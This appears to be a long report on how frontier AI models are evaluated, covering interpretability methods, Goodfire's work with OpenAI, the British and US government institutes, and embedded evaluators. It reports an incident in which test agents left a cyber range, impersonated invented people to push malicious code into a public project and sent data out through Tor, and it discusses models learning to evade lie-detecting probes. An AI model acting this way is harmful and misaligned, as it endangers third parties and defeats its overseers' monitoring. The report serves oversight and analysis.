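Storing the activations from all 80 layers for a million tokens would take about 1.3 TB, whereas the text itself takes roughly 4 MB. The data for one layer would fit on a memory stick, but a good decomposition can need a billion tokens or more, and a billion tokens takes 16.4 TB per layer. It is easier to run the decomposition on the machines that run the model and discard the activations after use, which developers also prefer for security.

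The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves, because each one helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite the list as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. For a list of activations $x$, it calculates the strength of every feature, $f$, and then a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

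ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off for any one token. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher chooses. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually fix the length of these columns, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

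Two competent teams can get different features from the same model if they choose different values of $\lambda$. Suppose one description of a token has an error of 4 and strengths that add up to 30, while another has an error of 1 and strengths that add up to 80. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 7 and 9, so training favours the simpler description. With $\lambda = 0.01$ they are 4.3 and 1.8, so training favours the more accurate one.

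A person or another AI model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and gives it a label. The label is a guess, so a feature labelled "deception" might respond to lies the model tells, or only to stories about liars.

To test the guess, the researcher changes the feature's strength from $f_i$ to a new value $f_i'$ while the model is running:

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's column in $W_d$. Adding only the difference keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so its errors do not affect the result. If weakening a "this is a test" feature makes the model misbehave more often, and equally large changes to unrelated features do not, then the feature probably helps cause the good behaviour. The comparison with unrelated features is important because large changes can also damage the model in general.

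| Step | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Record activations | Permission to read activations as the model runs, which is part of AL3 |
| Decompose them | The recorded activations and computing power, but no further access to the model |
| Label the features | The text that produced the activations |
| Change a feature | Permission to write new values into the running model and see its output |
| Trace the behaviour to its origin | Earlier checkpoints and training data |

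A contract should specify whether "access to activations" includes changing them, because an evaluator who can only read them can find correlations with the model's behavior but can't test what causes it.

The method has also disappointed some of its developers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstructions had lost a lot of information. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave autoencoders a lower priority. A customer who only wants a detector may not need a dictionary of features.

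### Goodfire's business

Goodfire started in 2024 and says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In April 2025, it announced a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic among the investors, and said it would spend part of the money on Ember, its interpretability platform. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes a second round, led by B Capital, that valued the company at $1.25 billion. Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part.

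Many of Goodfire's partners are not AI developers. It names the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with Radical AI on materials science. Scientists want to know what a model trained on biological data has learned, because it may have found a pattern they missed. With customers like these, Goodfire should find it easier than Irregular to survive a dispute with OpenAI.

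Goodfire says it has used interpretability to guide a language model's training and halve its hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It also reports finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Work like this is useful to sell, but it isn't auditing. The hallucination figure is the company's own, and a model whose rate fell from 40% to 20% would still be very unreliable.

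The commercial case for an independent interpretability company is that it can learn from many models. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that independent research across laboratories and types of model speeds up progress. A team inside OpenAI normally can't examine other developers' closed models. A vendor working with two developers could notice that their models fail in the same way, but confidentiality agreements may stop it from telling either one.

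### The agreement with OpenAI

Goodfire is one of four organisations in the first phase of what OpenAI calls independent evaluation of its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its researchers will analyse models during training runs to find faults and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

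*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the work centres on "model forensics". Goodfire will have access to internal signals from training and will look for known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. For instance, it could run the same prompts through two neighbouring checkpoints to see which features had grown stronger. It could then weaken one to test its effect and search the training data used between the two checkpoints for the cause. OpenAI could remove the faulty examples and repeat that part of the training run.

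Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four and says nobody has defined Goodfire's "deep access". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is reasonable. "Deep access" could mean reading activations from one checkpoint or changing them throughout a training run, which would be a much larger concession.

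According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. IT之家's account of the report says that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial deal. The two companies did not agree on a sale because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. All this rests on unnamed sources, and The Information's headline says only that OpenAI "explored" an acquisition.

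The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI was considering paying billions of dollars for Goodfire, so it evidently thought its in-house team was not enough.

### Independent research or contract work?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He seems right on both points. OpenAI justified the programme partly by the value of public reporting from independent assessments, but its own staff will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings.

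If the aim is to fix models, this lack of independence matters fairly little, just as a company doesn't need an independent auditor to debug its software. OpenAI has to live with the results, so it has good reason to want accurate advice, and it can test the advice by making the change and seeing whether the fault goes away. Close contact with OpenAI's staff probably makes the work better.

It matters more if OpenAI later cites the work as evidence that a model is safe. Goodfire would then be vouching for a model it had helped repair, and whose developer had recently discussed buying Goodfire. As with Apollo's joint research, someone else should also judge the finished model.

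Repair can also make the tools an evaluator would need for that judgement less reliable. Suppose OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever a lie-detecting probe was triggered. The model could learn to lie less or to lie in ways the probe misses, and the probe's readings would improve either way. Using the probe to find bad training examples is safer, because training then doesn't directly reward the model for fooling the probe. Goodfire could also keep some probes out of training and use them only as a final check, though a model that has learned to evade one probe may also evade similar ones.

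Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to IT之家. If that was Anthropic's share of the $50 million round, it supplied 2% of the money. A stake that small is unlikely to give Anthropic any control, but Goodfire would still have to disclose it under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. OpenAI seems to have been more worried about its models than about letting a company partly owned by a rival see its training runs.

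### Teams inside the developers

In-house teams can study a model throughout its development. They have the weights, the training data and the computing power, and they can talk to the people who designed the training. They can also act on their findings before launch. Anthropic's work on unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview is an example.

The developers have published a good deal of this research. In June 2024, the South Korean newspaper 매일경제 reported that OpenAI had found patterns inside GPT-4 that stood for particular concepts, such as profanity (*오픈AI, 챗GPT ‘환각’ 이유 밝힌다…역설계로 오작동 원인 추적*). OpenAI released its code and a tool that shows which words set off each concept. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the work exciting progress but said the technique needed refining to become more reliable. In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper on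 verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. That topic bears directly on how far evaluators can trust a model's account of itself.

Outsiders have to take much of this work on trust. They can read a paper about a closed model and try the method on another model, but they can't repeat the experiment. The developer also chooses what to study and publish, and a finding that made a forthcoming product look dangerous would be awkward to release.

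A company can also lose interest in interpretability research. The GPT-4 research came from OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on long-term risks. OpenAI had already disbanded the team when it published the results. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were among the authors. Other employees can continue such work, but outsiders have no say in whether they do.

### Open models and shared machines

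Anyone can download an open-weight model and do every step of the method without permission. Researchers can also publish without the developer's approval, and critics can check their results on the same model. For a university group, this is better than most of the access closed developers offer.

Companies have made interpretability research cheaper by releasing tools. In January 2025, Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which saved other researchers the cost of training their own. Google DeepMind has done the same for its open Gemma models. These releases also influence the field, because researchers tend to study models that have good tools.

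Weights alone don't show where a behaviour came from. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle, also publishes its models' training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour to its source in preference training, which teaches a model from examples of better and worse responses. This training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in one context or strengthening a habit that nobody thought to test for. An outsider studying Llama can find such a habit but can't look up the examples that caused it, because Meta doesn't publish Llama's training data.

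Large open models are still expensive to run. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB of memory, more than most single graphics processors have. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads with funding from the National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared machines. A researcher sends the service code specifying which activations to read or change, and the service runs the experiment and returns only the requested results. A researcher who wants the strength of one feature for a million tokens therefore receives about 2 MB of results instead of 16.4 GB of activations.

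A developer could offer the same kind of service for a closed model. It would still have to limit queries for security, but outsiders could test what causes the model's behavior without having a copy of the weights.

### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

Interpretability methods carry over from open models to closed ones better than specific findings do. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders on small models, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both showed that they could find recognisable concepts in much larger closed models. A student who learns to test features on Llama will know how to start on GPT or Claude.

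Features from one model don't transfer to another. An autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B takes 8,192 values as input, but Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096, so Goodfire had to train a separate one for each. Even models of the same width generally represent the same concept in different directions. A lie detector built on an open model therefore needs to be retrained and retested before use on a closed one.

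Claims about how often a behavior occurs are the least likely to carry over from open models to closed ones. Deception and evaluation awareness depend on a model's ability and training, and the strongest closed models have had long training with rewards that their developers don't fully describe. If an open model shows little unspoken awareness of being tested, that is almost no evidence about Mythos Preview. The auditing games have a similar limit because their flaws were planted.

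Positive findings in Ai2's models are more useful to other developers than negative ones. If preference training weakened a safeguard in one of these models, every developer that uses preference training has a reason to look for the same effect. Other developers' models could still have the effect even if researchers don't find it in Ai2's.

Outsiders could turn such a finding into a test for closed models. They would develop the experiment on an open model, write down the result they expect, and give the code to the developer. The developer would then train a new autoencoder or probe on its own model and run the experiment. This would take some of the developer's computing power and staff time but reveal few secrets. The outsiders would still have to trust the developer to run the code on the right model and return the real results.

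## Government institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union

University researchers mostly have to use open models, but governments have persuaded developers to share closed ones before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart don't depend on developers' fees, and a developer can't hire them as it would hire Irregular. They still need the developer's consent, and in September 2026 it became clear that AISI also needs the White House's.

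### Two institutes with very different budgets

Britain set up AISI within its science and technology ministry in 2023, after the first global summit on AI safety. The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST (2024) traces to an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware (*Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence".

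Neither institute is a regulator. AISI can't order a company to do anything, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the US government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so a president can change them without Congress's approval.

The US centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In July, Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer's funding ratio is lower because it included a federal loan that brought CAISI's funds for the year to about $15 million. Both funding ratios imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million.

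IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing power. The table compares the current budget with proposals.

| Annual budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| US centre, from Congress, 2026 | $10 million |
| US centre, including this year's share of the loan | About $15 million |
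| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for basic evaluations and standards | $26 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| AISI, from the two ratios | $80–90 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the AI readiness work in Trump's AI Action Plan | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act, a draft bill | $100 million |

IFP checked its estimates against the staffing of similar bodies, including AISI, so its larger figure is unsurprisingly close to AISI's budget. The White House prepared its own request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability led US officials to rush to set up a task force.

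### The agreements that supply the models

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

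According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, which can take place in classified settings. By the time the new agreements were announced, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department took down its web page about the agreements the same month, without explanation.

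AISI's arrangements are voluntary too. Developers trust it enough to let it switch off their cyber classifiers, and in return its skilled attackers tell them what to fix. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives this work two purposes, to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. The second purpose puts AISI in a similar position to Goodfire or Apollo, since it may later assess safeguards that it helped to repair.

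Governments also have knowledge that a vendor would struggle to match. IFP expects agencies such as the Department of Energy to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An evaluator with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified information about how such weapons work. A vendor without clearance has to rely on published science and its own experts, and may not recognise the most dangerous answers.

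### What the institutes found

The clearest public results come from tests of safeguards. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic said in September 2025 that they had worked with both institutes for about a year, and that the institutes' researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and a combined attack worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once in 75% of cases.

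AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using versions of the models that were not public. This access matters because a public model may have several layers of protection, and the first may stop a tester from learning anything about the second. With one layer switched off, the tester can find out whether the next would hold by itself.

AISI can also work fast. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The findings were widely cited by security experts, most of whom could not test the model because Anthropic was withholding it from the public.

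There is less recent public evidence of the US centre's work. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is some evidence that AISI's bigger budget buys better work, but it isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form.

### AISI's test incident

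An AISI evaluation in July 2026 produced an unplanned result. AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with one it already used. It ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, including 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked unsupervised over many steps to solve a security challenge.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one run. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, so the 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

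In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas Irregular's models had reached the internet because of a misunderstanding. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved in other runs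 where they had everything they needed.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The behaviour had gone undetected for about three days because nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI has since promised live monitoring, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

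AISI openly admitted its mistakes. It had fewer commercial reasons than Irregular to hold back, though it needs the goodwill of the two developers whose models it named. It warned GitHub, the platform the agents had used, before publishing, and said it intended to have METR review the incident. METR's expertise makes it a sensible choice, but AISI is one of its funders. Evaluators have the same trouble as developers in finding someone independent to review their conduct.

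### How Washington cut off AISI's early access

The most important models for AISI come from American companies, and in 2026 the US government took more control over who could use them. An executive order in June provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models, giving the US government access before any other trusted partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for including a model is classified. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

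SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. AISI was running Mythos 5 by the end of July, so it had either regained access or never lost it.

In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI,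 Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in those systems. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, and Mythos in April. The stated policy and AISI's tests are consistent if the US government gets access first and Britain second, so the White House may have seen the request as a delay, not a ban.

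AISI had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 before its launch and three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. A one-week US review in the same period would have left AISI one day with the first model and none with the second. To give both governments time to test, the developer would have to finish its model earlier or launch it later.

Mythos 5.1 is the one confirmed case of AISI losing pre-release access to a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month. The White House's request may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no reason. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

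De Zoete played down the gap, saying that AISI still tested models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". He has a point, since AISI already knew Mythos 5 and a small update needs less testing than a new generation. But confirming that an update is small requires testing it, and AISI had to rely on assurances from the developer or the US government that this one was.

On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the block. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, announced it the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. AISI is to receive early access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

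NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked whether the deal would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too harsh, because AISI's skills would still be useful for open models and for any model sold in Britain. But he is right about pre-release access, which a single request from the White House interrupted.

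### Political control of the US centre

The US centre's problems have come from its own government, not from foreign ones. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

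The centre has also had little say in the decisions its tests should inform, which limits how useful even an excellent evaluation can be. It appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June order took them offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' capabilities. According to Transformer, the outcome depended much more on a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders.

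In June the administration barred CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

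Some work is public. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes October's guidance on AI incidents, which the centre developed with two security agencies. Neither the assessment nor the guidance gives the public a measure of how risky a particular American model is.

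The centre's mandate also creates a conflict of interest. NIST describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government, and its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its officials therefore have to promote American AI and also report its dangers, which is a conflict even if no company pays them. AISI has a milder conflict of the same kind, because British ministers want investment from the companies whose models it tests.

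### What the institutes buy from others

Government institutes are customers as well as evaluators. AISI has paid Apollo Research to develop deception tests. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The two would design tests together. Developers could then volunteer to have Scale run the tests and choose whether to share the results with institutes in several countries, according to Scale AI.

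ExecutiveBiz presented the deal as a way to spare the government from building its own testing operation, which might not keep up with demand. The deal is a cooperative research agreement, so under US law the agency can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but can't pay Scale. Scale benefits instead from official approval, which should help it sell tests to developers.

The first benchmark appeared in October 2026, about 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. The government chose the subject, specialists selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

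The models were worse at judging risk. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts', and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A score of 67% does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions is only a small part of that work. The refusal result is more useful to a developer, which can change how its model handles such requests.

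The government keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Public money is well spent on such a test, because no single developer has much reason to pay for one that it can't see and that also evaluates its rivals' models.

Scale is an awkward choice of neutral evaluator, however. In June 2025, four months after the agreement, Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Scale's customers also include leading developers. In arguing for a new testing system, Scale says that Washington depends too heavily on developers to assess their own models. Hiring Scale only partly solves this problem, because one of those developers owns nearly half of it. The risk is smaller if the government selects the subject, keeps the questions and interprets the results, as Scale itself recommends.

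The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, buys expertise through public tenders. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Five covered types of risk, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The sixth was for software to run tests on AI agents. METR's paid advice to the Office on loss of control is work of this kind.

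Under a tender, the contractor works for a client other than the company it tests, so it has no reason to fear that a harsh finding will cost it the next contract, unless it also works for developers. Irregular and Apollo cannot avoid this problem. The sums are small, though. An average lot is worth about €1.5 million, compared with METR's annual revenue of $14 million before its recent fundraising. Tenders are also slow, and tests specified in advance may be out of date before the contractor delivers them. EU law lets the Office demand access to models on the European market, a power AISI lacks. This would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

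### Would a firmer legal footing help?

Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they evaluate, and their security clearances let them run tests that most vendors can't. These advantages probably make a well-funded institute the best outside evaluator for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks. Readers may still never see a result, because the developer can refuse to supply the model and the government can classify the report or choose not to publish it. In the United States, both access and publication now depend on the goodwill of the same administration.

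Some members of Congress want to make the US centre harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing role into law and double its appropriation to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that this would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better". A legal mandate could protect the centre from abolition and help it recruit, but would not by itself oblige developers to hand over models. To protect publication, Congress would also have to require the centre to release its findings, except material that could help an attacker.

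Lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. The Department of Energy is one candidate, because it already has national security laboratories and supercomputers. It would be better suited to secret weapons tests, though perhaps less suited to publishing reports. The secretary of energy also answers to the president, so the White House could remove a director there as easily as it removed Burns.

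## Anthropic and Accenture: a paid evaluator inside the company

Government institutes mostly test the models that developers hand over. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outsiders lasting access to the company itself, comparable to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was already a large customer and business partner, which made it an odd choice for a job that depends on independence. The terms Anthropic gave METR in October look much better.

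### Amodei's pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. AI's growing role in building its own successors had convinced him, as had the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training. His plan also called for coordination between companies in democracies and between governments worldwide, but Anthropic could embed evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

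A promise to slow down is hard to check from outside because a developer could delay a release while still training its next model, and its rivals might not find out. Amodei therefore called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any such promise. In a later passage, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He also expected voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to give outside evaluators similar access.

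### What an embedded evaluator can see

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. This lets them check whether the company keeps its commitments. For example, a developer might promise to test every new model for sabotage before its own staff may use it. An outside tester who receives the finished model can run the same test, but can't tell whether the developer ran it before staff began using the model. An embedded evaluator could compare the test date with the date of first internal use in the logs, then ask the engineer in charge to explain any discrepancy.

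Apollo Research cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of harm that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch. It also worries that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it says it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Albert Ziegler leads AI work at XBOW, a security company that has had early access to unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. His remarks to CNBC appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Like Apollo, he thinks a tester may need to study both a model and the system around it, including its instructions, tools and permissions. Even then, he said, a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that nobody tried.

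Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason to embed evaluators. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can study that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluators about documents that readers can't see, so an embedded evaluator needs to be more clearly independent than one whose tests other people can repeat.

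### Bank examiners without the powers

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the two jobs are fundamentally different. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate and report, but would have no legal power to stop a model's training or release. Hill thinks that if the company also picks the evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, they look a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

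Hill is right about the powers, though she concedes that real supervisors have a mixed record. They have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and critics have often accused them of getting too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small rivals.

An evaluator without a veto can still influence a company by publishing. Ziegler said his team could force a developer to make an informed decision before a release, even though the developer makes the final choice. A developer can ignore a private warning with little harm to its reputation, but customers, governments and its own staff will want an explanation if the warning is public. An embedded evaluator that needs permission to publish therefore loses most of its power.

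### The agreement of 18 September

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will evaluate Anthropic's models, red-team them (try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, the agreement is not exclusive, Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

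Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, more than twice the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, $200 million would pay for about 570 people.

The headline sum doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay for an assessment of itself. The companies "expect" to invest the money, which is weaker than a commitment. "Building capacity" could also cover recruitment, software and computing power, including some that Accenture later uses for other clients.

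The companies also did not publicly settle the most important terms: when the work would start, how Accenture would report, and whether it could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that many details were "still being worked out". Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and promised more detail as the work began. Meanwhile, it would continue to train and release frontier models.

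### Customer, partner and judge

Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a joint operation to help companies adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. TechInformed reported that they would include engineers who build Claude into clients' systems, and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) calls Accenture's deployment of Claude Code Anthropic's largest.

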